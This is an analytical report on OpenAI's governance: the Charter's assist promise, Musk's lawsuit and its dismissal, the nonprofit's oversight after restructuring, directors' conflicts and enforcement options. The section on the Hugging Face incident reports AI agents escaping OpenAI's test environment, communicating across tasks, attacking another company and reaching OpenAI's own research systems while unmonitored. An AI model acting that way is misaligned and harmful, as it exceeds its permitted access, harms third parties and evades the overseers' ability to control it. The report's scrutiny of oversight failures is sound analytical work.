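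OpenAI could legally keep some of its promises. The Sherman Act's rule on restraints of trade applies to agreements, so OpenAI could decide alone to stop training more capable models. It could also publish its safety research for everyone, including the rival. The greatest legal risk would be in the individual agreements through which OpenAI planned to provide the rest of its assistance. A merger review can take a year or more, a large part of a two-year period, so OpenAI would have to start well before it was certain that the rival would succeed.

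### Whether the promise is too vague to apply

A sceptic could conclude that the promise will never take effect. OpenAI sets the threshold for acting on it, judges whether a rival qualifies, decides what counts as help and can say that it is ahead itself. It also has more to lose each year by giving up the race. In October 2026 it was seeking about $30 billion from investors at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion, according to 新智元, and investors at that price expect it to compete.

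Vague duties can still work if someone has authority to decide each case and earlier decisions guide later ones, as when courts apply standards such as "reasonable care." The Charter's promise has neither a judge nor earlier cases. OpenAI could fix much of this before a rival comes close to AGI by naming the people who decide, requiring them to review the leading developers every few months, and listing the help it would offer first. It could also ask the US Justice Department in advance whether the department would challenge a particular kind of agreement.

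Without such preparation, a claim that the conditions have not been met is hard to believe, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone there has checked. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that it still stood by the commitment, and to describe what it had done to prepare. Bonta's office can ask the company's senior staff the same questions at its quarterly meetings, without waiting for a published answer.

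## What did Elon Musk's lawsuit change?

Musk's lawsuit was the only attempt to enforce OpenAI's founding promises that went to trial. The court dismissed the case in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and the jury never decided whether OpenAI had broken those promises. No court order changed OpenAI's structure, but the case made many private documents public and produced a ruling that may help donors to other charities.

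### The claims and the remedies

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June, and filed a larger one in federal court in August. In its motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) counted 26 claims, of which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had already dismissed 13, including racketeering and breach of an express contract. Musk himself dropped his fraud claims on 25 April 2026, two days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

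Three claims reached the jury:

- **Breach of charitable trust:** Musk said he had given OpenAI about $38 million on condition that it remain a nonprofit and open-source its technology, and that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had broken both conditions.
- **Unjust enrichment:** He said they had kept benefits from his gifts that they ought in fairness to give up.
- **Aiding and abetting:** He said Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its duty. To win, he had to prove that Microsoft gave substantial help and actually knew of the breach.

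The judge left Musk's antitrust claims, and OpenAI's counterclaims against him, for a second phase that this jury did not hear.

Musk asked the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and to dismantle the for-profit business, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The maximum was slightly more than the nonprofit's equity at the end of 2025. The nonprofit would have gained less than the full amount, because OpenAI's for-profit business, in which it owned 26%, would have paid part of it.

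### Whether a donor could sue

A charitable trust exists when someone hands over property, shows an intention to create a trust, and gives it a charitable purpose. Musk had only emails, not a gift agreement. OpenAI argued that he could not sue even if he had created a trust, because California had traditionally left enforcement to its attorney general and to people with a definite interest in the property.

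Gonzalez Rogers rejected this in a January 2026 ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She relied partly on a 2005 case in which a California court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart surgery that the University of California, Los Angeles had failed to fill properly. She also relied on the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of the law by legal scholars. Its 1959 edition said the creator of a charitable trust could not sue to enforce it, but the 2012 edition says the creator can.

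OpenAI raised the serious objection that no California court had adopted that change and that a federal judge has to apply state law as it stands. The university's donor had also written conditions into the gift, including where the money should go if the university failed to meet them.

Musk had given the money indirectly, which raised another difficulty. Some went through YC.org, which received donations for OpenAI until it had its own tax exemption. The rest went through donor-advised funds, accounts at organisations such as Fidelity and Vanguard that let a donor take a tax deduction at once and recommend a charity later. The organisation holding the account legally owns the money and may ignore the donor's advice. OpenAI therefore argued that Musk no longer had a legal interest in the money. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because Musk had advised the funds to pay OpenAI and they had done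 so. She wrote that ruling otherwise would make a large share of charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers left for trial the question of whether the trust existed. A gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust, and OpenAI pointed out that its tax filings and audited accounts reported no gifts restricted by donors. But Musk testified that he had attached his two conditions to his gifts. The judge held that a condition could help create a trust even if it matched what the charity already planned to do.

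### The refusal of an injunction in March 2025

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI's restructuring until the trial. The judge refused on 4 March 2025. Musk had to show that he would probably win, and she called the existence of a trust a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also noted evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

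Her other remarks were less favourable to OpenAI. Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025) reported that she agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm". She wrote that Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves, and that fairness would favour an injunction if there was a trust and OpenAI was breaching it. She offered an early trial on that claim in autumn 2025, because the whole case might not be ready until 2027 or 2028.

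In *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, Lovely quotes Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at UCLA, calling the ruling "a big win for Musk". Dorff thought OpenAI would struggle if the case got past the question of standing, because a charity may normally change its purpose only when the old one is obsolete. The March of Dimes, for example, found a new cause after polio had almost disappeared. OpenAI could argue that it was changing only its structure, though Dorff considered control of the company uniquely suited to achieving its purpose.

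Others thought commentators were reading too much into the ruling, as *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* argues. They have the stronger case, because the judge's remarks about fairness assumed that a trust existed and had been breached, and she had found neither. Her remarks showed that she took the possible harm seriously, but not that she thought the restructuring was illegal.

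### What the founders intended

The best evidence for Musk came from the other founders' files. Early documents show the founders agreeing that the nonprofit would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". The certificate of incorporation had no rule about control of a future business, so this agreement is the closest the founders came to promising that the nonprofit would keep what it built. In 2019 OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the for-profit. The nonprofit still controlled both, but no longer owned the intellectual property directly.

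In September 2017, as the talks about a for-profit were failing, Musk told his co-founders to leave or continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding them until they committed to staying. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis. That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Brockman testified at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

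These notes are damaging, but they are one founder's thoughts during a quarrel, and OpenAI did not create its for-profit until 2019. They are stronger evidence that Brockman doubted his own assurances than that anyone had promised never to create a for-profit. Musk had also donated most of his $38 million before he received those assurances. Just under $10 million came after he left the board in February 2018, all of it for office rent.

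OpenAI answered that Musk had also wanted a for-profit, as long as he controlled it. He had sought a majority stake in 2017 and later proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". OpenAI said it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI.

Musk's conduct makes it hard to believe that he always considered a for-profit unacceptable. It does not rule out a narrower version of his claim, that after his co-founders refused him control, he kept donating on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. The jury could have accepted that version and still found the understanding too vague to create a trust.

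### The trial and the verdict

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk told the jury that "it's not OK to steal a charity". His lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Sarah Eddy, representing OpenAI, said Musk had given his money without conditions.

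The nine jurors served only as advisers. Judges traditionally decide disputes about trusts themselves, and a judge who uses an advisory jury does not have to follow its verdict. Gonzalez Rogers had said she would accept the verdict.

The jurors first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. According to FindLaw, he had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, starting when he discovered, or should have discovered, the facts behind his claims.

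| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | Altman sends Musk draft terms for the for-profit, OpenAI LP |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP; Musk asks Altman to make clear that he has no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| September 2020 | Musk writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft", and makes his last payment |
| **August 2021** | **Cut-off for the charitable trust claim** |
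| **August 2022** | **Cut-off for the unjust enrichment claim** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion |
| August 2024 | Musk sues in federal court |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he could not have known the full extent until Microsoft's $10 billion investment. The January ruling gave this some support. Altman had told Musk in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit", and there was no evidence that Altman had told him how high the cap was or that the nonprofit had transferred nearly everything it had. But Musk's account is hard to reconcile with his public comment of September 2020, almost a year before the earlier cut-off. He also argued that the 2023 investment had removed the profit caps, although Microsoft's terms that year included a new cap.

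On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had filed both claims too late. It found for Microsoft on the same ground. The judge adopted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims.

The lawyers disagreed about what the decision meant. Molo called the time limit a technical defence and stressed that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called the decision "a substantive one" and said the jury had found Musk's stories to be "not facts". Savitt was right that the jury had rejected Musk's account of when he learned of the changes. But he went too far in treating this as a finding about OpenAI's conduct, because a person can know about a real breach of trust for years and sue too late.

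### The appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*. It is unclear whether he has filed. An appeal is usually due within 30 days of a final judgment, but if the second-phase claims are still open, the judgment may not be final and the 30 days may not have begun.

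Musk's chances on appeal look poor. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Even if he won the appeal, a court would still have to decide whether a trust existed and whether OpenAI had breached it.

### Musk as a competitor

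Musk launched an AI company, xAI, about a year and a half before he sued, so a victory could have removed a competitor's leaders and broken up its business. He had also bid for the nonprofit's assets, and he admitted on the witness stand that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's separate lawsuit accusing OpenAI of taking trade secrets (Stempel, 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*).

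OpenAI had good reason to call the lawsuit an attack by a competitor. But Musk was asking for damages to go to the nonprofit, and former OpenAI employees with no rival company to promote had also objected to the loss of nonprofit control. Musk's competitive motive is a reason to distrust his account of what he believed and when, which is the question he lost on. It doesn't affect the evidence from Brockman's notes or Microsoft's emails, which date from years before xAI existed.

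### Effects on the restructuring

The verdict did not change OpenAI's structure. If the lawsuit influenced that structure, it did so mainly through the March 2025 ruling, which came nine weeks before OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Gonzalez Rogers had repeatedly noted that the attorneys general could sue even if Musk could not, and Lovely argued that this put pressure on both attorneys general to act. Dorff warned that directors who put their own interests above the public's could be personally liable for the charity's losses.

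The ruling probably strengthened the attorneys general's position, but it was not decisive. Both were already investigating, and Delaware's had told the court in December 2024 that she would scrutinise any restructuring. OpenAI did not mention the court when it explained its change of plan.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, six months before the trial began and in time to secure SoftBank's money, although Dorff had expected the pending trial to be "a pretty big impediment" to moving quickly. Investors took the risk that a court might later undo the deal, and by the verdict they valued the company at $852 billion. The case may have delayed the stock-market listing more than it delayed the restructuring, since OpenAI filed confidentially for the listing within weeks of winning.

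OpenAI has not published its legal costs. Two large law firms represented it through months of document searches and a three-week trial, but their fees would be small compared with the billions it was raising. The case also took up its leaders' time and exposed them to questioning under oath about their honesty.

### What the public learned

The lawsuit's clearest effect was to bring out facts that OpenAI had not volunteered. Much of what the public knows about the profit caps comes from it, including how they varied between Microsoft's investments:

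| Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in 2019 | $20 billion | 20 |
| $2 billion in 2021 | $12 billion | 6 |
| $10 billion in 2023 | $60 billion, before annual increases | 6 |

The documents also show that OpenAI was considering an end to nonprofit control nine months before it released ChatGPT and almost two years before the board dismissed Altman. In February 2022, Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft that aimed, among other things, to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", meaning the risk that a charity will break the law by serving private interests.

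In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded open research so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". The judge considered the email part of the evidence that Microsoft might have known of a breach, but the jury never reached that question.

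OpenAI's motion also shows when the organization dropped its legal commitment to open source. In April 2020, while Musk was still paying OpenAI's rent, its certificate replaced the aim to "open source technology" with an aim to "distribute" it.

### Lawsuits by other donors

The verdict sets almost no legal precedent, because the jury decided only what Musk knew and when, though PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that he called it a "terrible precedent". The January ruling matters more to other donors. They can use its reasoning to argue that they may sue to enforce the conditions of a gift, even one made through a donor-advised fund. But the ruling is a federal trial court's reading of California law, so it does not bind other judges.

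Musk's complaint does raise a real difficulty for donors to a charity that changes gradually. A donor who sues at the first step may be told that nothing important has happened, and one who waits may be too late. OpenAI could have answered a lawsuit in 2019 by pointing out that the nonprofit controlled the new business and that investors' returns were capped. A time limit on lawsuits is still fair to charities, which cannot easily defend decisions from many years ago, but it favours donors who put their conditions in writing and watch closely.

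An appeal could also endanger the January ruling, which helps donors. OpenAI could defend its victory on other grounds, including its argument that Musk never had the right to sue. If the Ninth Circuit agreed, its decision would replace the January ruling with one much less favourable to donors, and it would bind federal trial courts across the western states.

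## Has the nonprofit controlled the company since the restructuring?

Musk's trial also produced the first public sworn testimony about how the nonprofit has used its powers. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had delayed models. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a grantmaking organization. OpenAI has kept the nonprofit's formal powers since October 2025, but the nonprofit is not publicly known to have made the company do anything its managers opposed. The hardest test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. What the committee knew beforehand is still unclear.

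### The first year against the conditions

In September 2026, the Not For Private Gain coalition compared OpenAI's conduct with its agreements with the two attorneys general. The coalition often presumed that OpenAI had complied when nothing public suggested otherwise. In the December column below, "met" appears only where there is public evidence of compliance.

| Condition | Coalition's rating, September | Position in early December | Reason |
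|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors | Compliant | Met | It still holds the Class N shares |
| Company keeps the mission and publishes the Charter | Compliant | Met | No known change to either |
| Committee can halt a release | Compliant | Met | Kolter testified to two formal delays |
| Committee's chair is not a company director | Presumed compliant | Met | Kolter is still chair |
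| A second director serves only the nonprofit | To be determined | Met in Delaware, doubtful in California | Paul Christiano joined in September |
| Directors decide safety issues by the mission alone | Potentially noncompliant | Doubtful | The rule is in the certificate, but July's incident raised questions |
| Company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | Doubtful | No known oversight staff |
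| Most company directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Doubtful | Six have business ties to OpenAI or its market |
| OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers | Partially compliant | Doubtful | It added protections, but lawsuits call them inadequate |
| Company reports publicly each year | To be determined | Doubtful | No sign of a report |
| Committee has a contractual right to approve safety decisions | Presumed compliant | Unknown | The contract is private |
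| Company has conflict policies and three independent board committees | Uncertain | Unknown | OpenAI has published no details |
| Directors take training, and leaders meet the attorneys general | Presumed compliant | Unknown | Both happen in private |

The coalition's doubt about the mission-only rule needs qualifying, because a serious accident can happen without any director weighing profits. To prove a breach, an attorney general would have to find a decision by the directors and show that shareholders' returns influenced it. If engineers resumed a risky test to meet a deadline and no director knew, the directors would not have broken the rule, OpenAI's strictest promise, even if the company had been careless.

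### The missing annual report

The company had not published its first annual report on the mission by September 2026, and does not appear to have done so by early December.

The report may not be late. The agreement with the California Attorney General requires reports "at least annually" but sets no date. The natural deadline was 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring, but OpenAI could argue that "annually" means once per calendar year, which would give it until the end of December. A delay of a few weeks would matter little legally, but the report is the only document about the nonprofit's oversight that OpenAI has promised to make public.

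Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the committee delayed models, what staff it had, and how it learned of safety incidents. The coalition also wanted to know whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The answer would help show how broadly OpenAI interprets "safety and security".

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, has already published a report of this kind. *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five goals, beginning with solving the technical problems of AI safety. Anthropic defined those goals itself, and the foreword emphasizes successes such as designing proteins and helping health workers respond to an Ebola outbreak, so the report is weak evidence of how well the company behaves. Its most useful feature is a closing commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold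 Anthropic to its public purpose. OpenAI could likewise let the Safety and Security Committee write part of its report.

### Nine directors on both boards

Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Christiano. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026.

This overlap weakens the nonprofit's main power, which is the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Not For Private Gain argued in a November 2025 statement that this right would be "effectively meaningless" if the people on both boards were loyal primarily to the company. If the nonprofit's board had asked after the July incident whether the company's directors had supervised management properly, nine of its ten members would have been judging their own work.

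The nonprofit benefits from sharing directors with the company, because they learn things about the business that a separate charity board might never hear. But it also needs some way to stop them from treating the company's interests as the nonprofit's. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked in October 2025 for details of safeguards for the nonprofit's independence.

The rest of the board can easily outvote the two directors who serve only the nonprofit, but those two have more influence on the Safety and Security Committee. If all four members from October 2025 remain, Christiano's arrival brings the committee to five, and he and Kolter need only one more vote for a majority. The committee is therefore much more likely than the board to make an independent decision.

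### Christiano and the word "current"

Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In his government post he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models.

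The two states used different wording for the condition he was supposed to satisfy. The Delaware Department of Justice gave the nonprofit a year to have at least two directors, one of them the committee's chair, who were not on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano clearly meet that requirement.

California required that, within a year, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means at the signing of the agreement, Christiano, who was not a director then, does not count. In that case, one of the directors then on both boards had to give up the company seat, and none of those who remain has done so.

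Other parts of the agreement support this strict reading. They refer to the mission "as currently codified" and to the committee's "current practice prior to the Recapitalization", and both phrases describe things as they stood in October 2025. OpenAI could argue that "current" means anyone who is a director when the year ends, but then the word would add nothing, since everyone serving on the board is a current director.

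The purpose of the condition favours OpenAI, because a newcomer who has never been a company director is probably more independent than someone who has just left its board. Even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepted that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, though "just barely". Still, the strict reading would have reduced the number of people who sat on both boards from nine to eight, and his appointment did not. OpenAI probably achieved what California wanted without following the condition's exact words. Bonta could remove the doubt by accepting the appointment in writing.

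The *Report Card* also suggested that the appointment was a publicity move, since it came about seven weeks before the deadline and during an uproar over OpenAI's safety practices. It may have been, but that is not evidence that Christiano will be compliant. He has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. If OpenAI had only wanted a friendly director, it could have chosen someone less critical.

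### Directors' and executives' business interests

Several people who oversee or run OpenAI have a financial interest in companies that do business with it. The table combines findings from Not For Private Gain and the *Report Card*, which drew partly on documents from Musk's lawsuit.

| Person | Role at OpenAI | Outside interest | Connection with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive; on both boards | Shares in the chipmaker Cerebras; about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion energy company | $20 billion contract with Cerebras; talks on buying power from Helion |
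| Greg Brockman | President | Shares in Cerebras | The Cerebras contract |
| Adam D'Angelo | On both boards and the safety committee | Shares in Cerebras; runs Quora | The Cerebras contract; Quora's chatbot service is a major customer |
| Bret Taylor | Chair of both boards | Runs the software company Sierra | Sierra builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | On both boards | Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm | The firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
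| David Vélez | On both boards | Runs Nubank | Customer |
| Robin Vince | On both boards | Runs BNY | Customer |

Altman's holdings in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion in total.

Some of these interests are more worrying than others. BNY would be a large bank without OpenAI's software, so Vince has little to gain from a particular decision about a model. Taylor and D'Angelo run businesses whose products rely on OpenAI's models, so a delayed release could affect them directly. The Cerebras contract is more serious still. OpenAI signed it about two months after its agreement with California, and the public does not know how large Brockman's and D'Angelo's holdings are.

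D'Angelo's shares matter most because he sits on the safety committee. If the committee ordered a long pause, OpenAI might need fewer chips, and Cerebras would probably lose value. The mission-only rule forbids him to take that into account, but it is harder to enforce than a ban on having such a financial interest would be.

The *Report Card* calls these dealings a "pattern of self-dealing", which goes further than the facts it gives. The contracts could be fair if the people with a financial interest in them disclosed it and left the decisions to others. A company that buys chips and electricity on this scale will also struggle to avoid every business its leaders have invested in.

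OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by showing that it followed proper procedures. It promised California "robust" conflict-of-interest policies and three committees of independent directors, one each for audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain could not confirm that the committees existed, and OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict policy. OpenAI had published its 2019 rule, which kept directors with a stake in the business out of some votes but did not cover suppliers or customers.

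Whether the company's board has an independent majority depends on how independence is defined. Altman is the only employee on the board, so it easily has one if the test is employment. If the business ties that Not For Private Gain identified were disqualifying, six of the nine shared directors would fail, leaving Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The agreement lets the company's board decide which relationships count, so directors with such ties take part in that decision.

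### What the committee has done

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that, besides the two formal delays he described in court, the committee had on many other occasions asked for more information before its final review, and that waiting for it had delayed the model.

This is the best evidence that the nonprofit has influenced the company's conduct. It shows that the committee reads what the company submits and sometimes finds it inadequate. But the committee has had its authority since September 2024, so one or both of the formal delays may have come before the restructuring. The lack of resistance that Kolter reported may mean that the company respects the committee, or that the delays were too short to do it much harm.

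When a lawyer asked Taylor during his testimony whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He said that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization".

Taylor was answering a question about research, and nobody expects the nonprofit to run its own laboratory, but his answer left out the nonprofit's most important job. The attorneys general kept the committee in the nonprofit so that somebody other than the company would have the final say on safety. When he welcomed Christiano in September, Taylor spoke of strengthening "the Board's oversight", which is closer to what OpenAI agreed to, but he said this after the July incident.

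The nonprofit's hiring so far fits Taylor's description in court. Not For Private Gain found that the announced hires work on grants and general operations, and found no public evidence of anyone assigned to oversee the company. A lack of money can't explain this, because twenty specialists at an assumed $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, about 0.01% of the value of the nonprofit's stake in the company.

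The committee has no staff of its own, so it has to rely on the company's safety teams, which have been unstable. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure in July, days before the company disclosed the break-in. The *Report Card* says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, including its Preparedness team shortly before the incident. But the report's more detailed account spreads those closures over roughly two years, so some came before the agreement. OpenAI may also have moved the work elsewhere instead of ending it. Either way, part-time directors will find it harder to know whom to ask.

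### The Hugging Face incident

About 700 AI agents that had left OpenAI's test environment took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. They copied some of Hugging Face's private code and gained access to parts of OpenAI's research systems.

OpenAI had several warnings, according to Not For Private Gain, which drew on OpenAI's reports and press coverage:

- **May:** A team at OpenAI noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating, but did not understand the significance.
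- **27 June:** Staff linked suspicious activity to the test, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** Agents crashed one of OpenAI's internal servers. OpenAI fixed the problem and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face told the public about the attack. Only then did OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble did not run on these tests. One employee said "related incidents have been happening for a while".

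Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about any of this before the attack. Staff may not have grasped how serious the early signs were, and so not reported them. Managers may have understood the danger but had no instruction to report it. Or the committee may have known and allowed testing to continue. The last possibility would reflect worst on the directors' judgement, but either of the others would mean the committee had no reliable way of learning about dangerous events.

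The California agreement entitles Kolter to safety information that the company shares with its own board, so managers do not have to tell him anything they have not told the board. The nonprofit can ask for more under its general right to the company's resources, but its directors first have to suspect that something is wrong.

The committee may also have reviewed models too late to catch dangers that arise earlier in development. All the delays Kolter described in May concerned decisions about releasing models, but the July incident involved models still in training and testing.

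The committee had the authority to act sooner, because its remit covers developing models as well as releasing them. It could have demanded that monitors run on every dangerous test, or that staff notify Kolter whenever a model gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI has published nothing that shows whether the committee had made either demand.

After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. The agreements give the committee that role, but it was awkward because one question to investigate was whether the committee's own oversight had failed. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published a separate investigation on 26 August, the day OpenAI released its technical report. As its title indicates, the METR and Redwood investigation covered the agents' behaviour rather than the directors'.

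### OpenAI's reply and its reforms

OpenAI called the incident a potential "warning shot" about losing control of AI and presented the problem as one that also affects other organisations' tests. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that two outside groups testing its models had found further cases of activity beyond the intended limits. It attributed these cases to how the tests were set up, combined with the models' growing abilities. Anthropic and Meta had similar incidents. These cases support OpenAI's claim that the problem is general, but they do not explain why it resumed its own tests three days after agents had crashed a server.

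In August OpenAI paused many training and testing jobs on Astra, its next major model, until they met stricter security requirements. The pause was a real setback in a close race. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain does not say in its account whether the committee had any part in either decision.

On 1 September, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had given any model that rating. The rating means that Astra, with suitable tools, can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had promised to update its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is safe to release, before any model reached a critical level. But the version in force in early September still dated from April 2025 and did not include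 the committee's power to stop a release.

OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework. Not For Private Gain objected that the company was writing its safeguards when it already needed them. The committee had the authority to demand the update months earlier, and the framework called for a review at least once a year. OpenAI has since released Astra, so the committee must have allowed the release, but this does not show whether it imposed conditions.

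In September OpenAI disclosed more safety incidents and set up a process for reporting them. It also asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, for stronger rules, including shutdown controls and independent audits. The *Report Card* replied that the company's own reforms were still voluntary.

The most substantial reform, which came on 16 November, the day California sued, was to have four outside research groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the arrangements cover discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication of the results.

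People working inside OpenAI are much more likely to notice a missing monitor than directors who read a summary before a meeting. If they can report directly to the committee, they could make up for much of the committee's lack of staff. But if the company decides what they may see and whether the programme continues, it will have improved its safety without making the nonprofit any more independent.

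### Evidence of independent control

The nonprofit could keep all its formal powers and still agree to whatever the company's managers want. Better evidence of independent control would be a decision that disadvantaged the company and that its managers would not have made on their own. The public record contains no clear example. Kolter described delays that nobody resisted, OpenAI had agreed in advance to appoint another nonprofit-only director, and the Astra pauses followed an incident that had already damaged the company's reputation.

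Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion about the whole industry. It compares Google, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose structures are intended to protect a public mission, and argues that all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests because AI requires so much capital. OpenAI's first year mostly fits that description. The committee's delays are a partial exception, because the company waited, though briefly, for a body that was not allowed to consider profit.

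A defender of OpenAI could fairly say that good oversight often produces little visible conflict. Managers who expect the committee to reject an unsafe model will fix it before asking for approval, so outsiders would see few refusals even though the committee had changed the company's behaviour. This may explain part of the record on releases, but it does not explain well why the company kept testing in July despite repeated warnings.

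The committee's private records could show which account is right. They should show how long the two delays lasted, whether managers had wanted to go ahead, and what conditions, if any, the committee set for Astra. They should also show whether anyone contacted Kolter between 27 June, when staff linked the suspicious activity to OpenAI's test, and 16 July, when Hugging Face made the attack public.

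## Who can enforce the remaining commitments, and what would a stock-market listing do to them?

Outsiders are unlikely to see the committee's records unless an official or a court demands them. The two attorneys general who approved the restructuring have the clearest right to enforce its terms, but California's Rob Bonta relied on more general laws when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. A stock-market listing would make the nonprofit's control harder to use, but would not in itself end it. A listing would also allow many more shareholders to sue, and it would require OpenAI to publish documents it has kept private.

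### What each enforcer would have to prove

| Who could act | What they would have to prove | What they could win |
|---|---|---|
| Either attorney general, under charity law | The nonprofit's directors misused its assets or abandoned its purpose | Return of assets, removal of directors, or an order blocking a transaction |
| California's attorney general, under the October 2025 agreement | OpenAI broke a term, or withheld an important fact before the deal | An order to comply, or freedom to challenge the deal |
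| The nonprofit's board | Nothing, to remove a director; a breach of contract, to sue the company | New directors, or an order to obey the safety committee |
| Large shareholders | The directors' balance between profit and the mission was indefensible | Usually an order, seldom money |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets | OpenAI misled investors about something important | Penalties, corrected disclosures, or a delayed listing |
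| Any state's attorney general, under consumer law | OpenAI deceived or harmed the state's residents | Penalties, repayment, and changes to its practices |

Charity law gives the attorneys general their widest powers. The April 2025 petition to Bonta, published by the San Francisco Foundation, cites California court decisions from 1967 and 1999 to support the rule that a charity holds all its assets in trust for its purpose and that the attorney general must protect them. But judges usually leave directors' honest decisions alone, so to challenge one, an attorney general would need evidence of what the directors knew and why they acted.

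The October 2025 agreement is easier to apply because its terms are specific. But only the nonprofit and the California Attorney General are parties to it, although many of its terms describe what the company will do. If the company never published its annual report, the Attorney General would have to sue the nonprofit and ask the court to order it to use its powers over the company. A judge would have good reason to agree, since the nonprofit can replace all of the company's directors, but this would be slower than suing the company directly.

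Bonta could also revisit the restructuring. He agreed not to oppose it on condition that OpenAI had left out no material fact, and he reserved all his rights (¶¶22, 28). If he found that OpenAI had hidden a serious safety problem or a profit forecast, he could argue that his promise no longer bound him. A judge would probably not undo the whole deal, because investors have since committed more than $100 billion based on the new structure. An order giving the nonprofit more shares or stronger powers would be more realistic.

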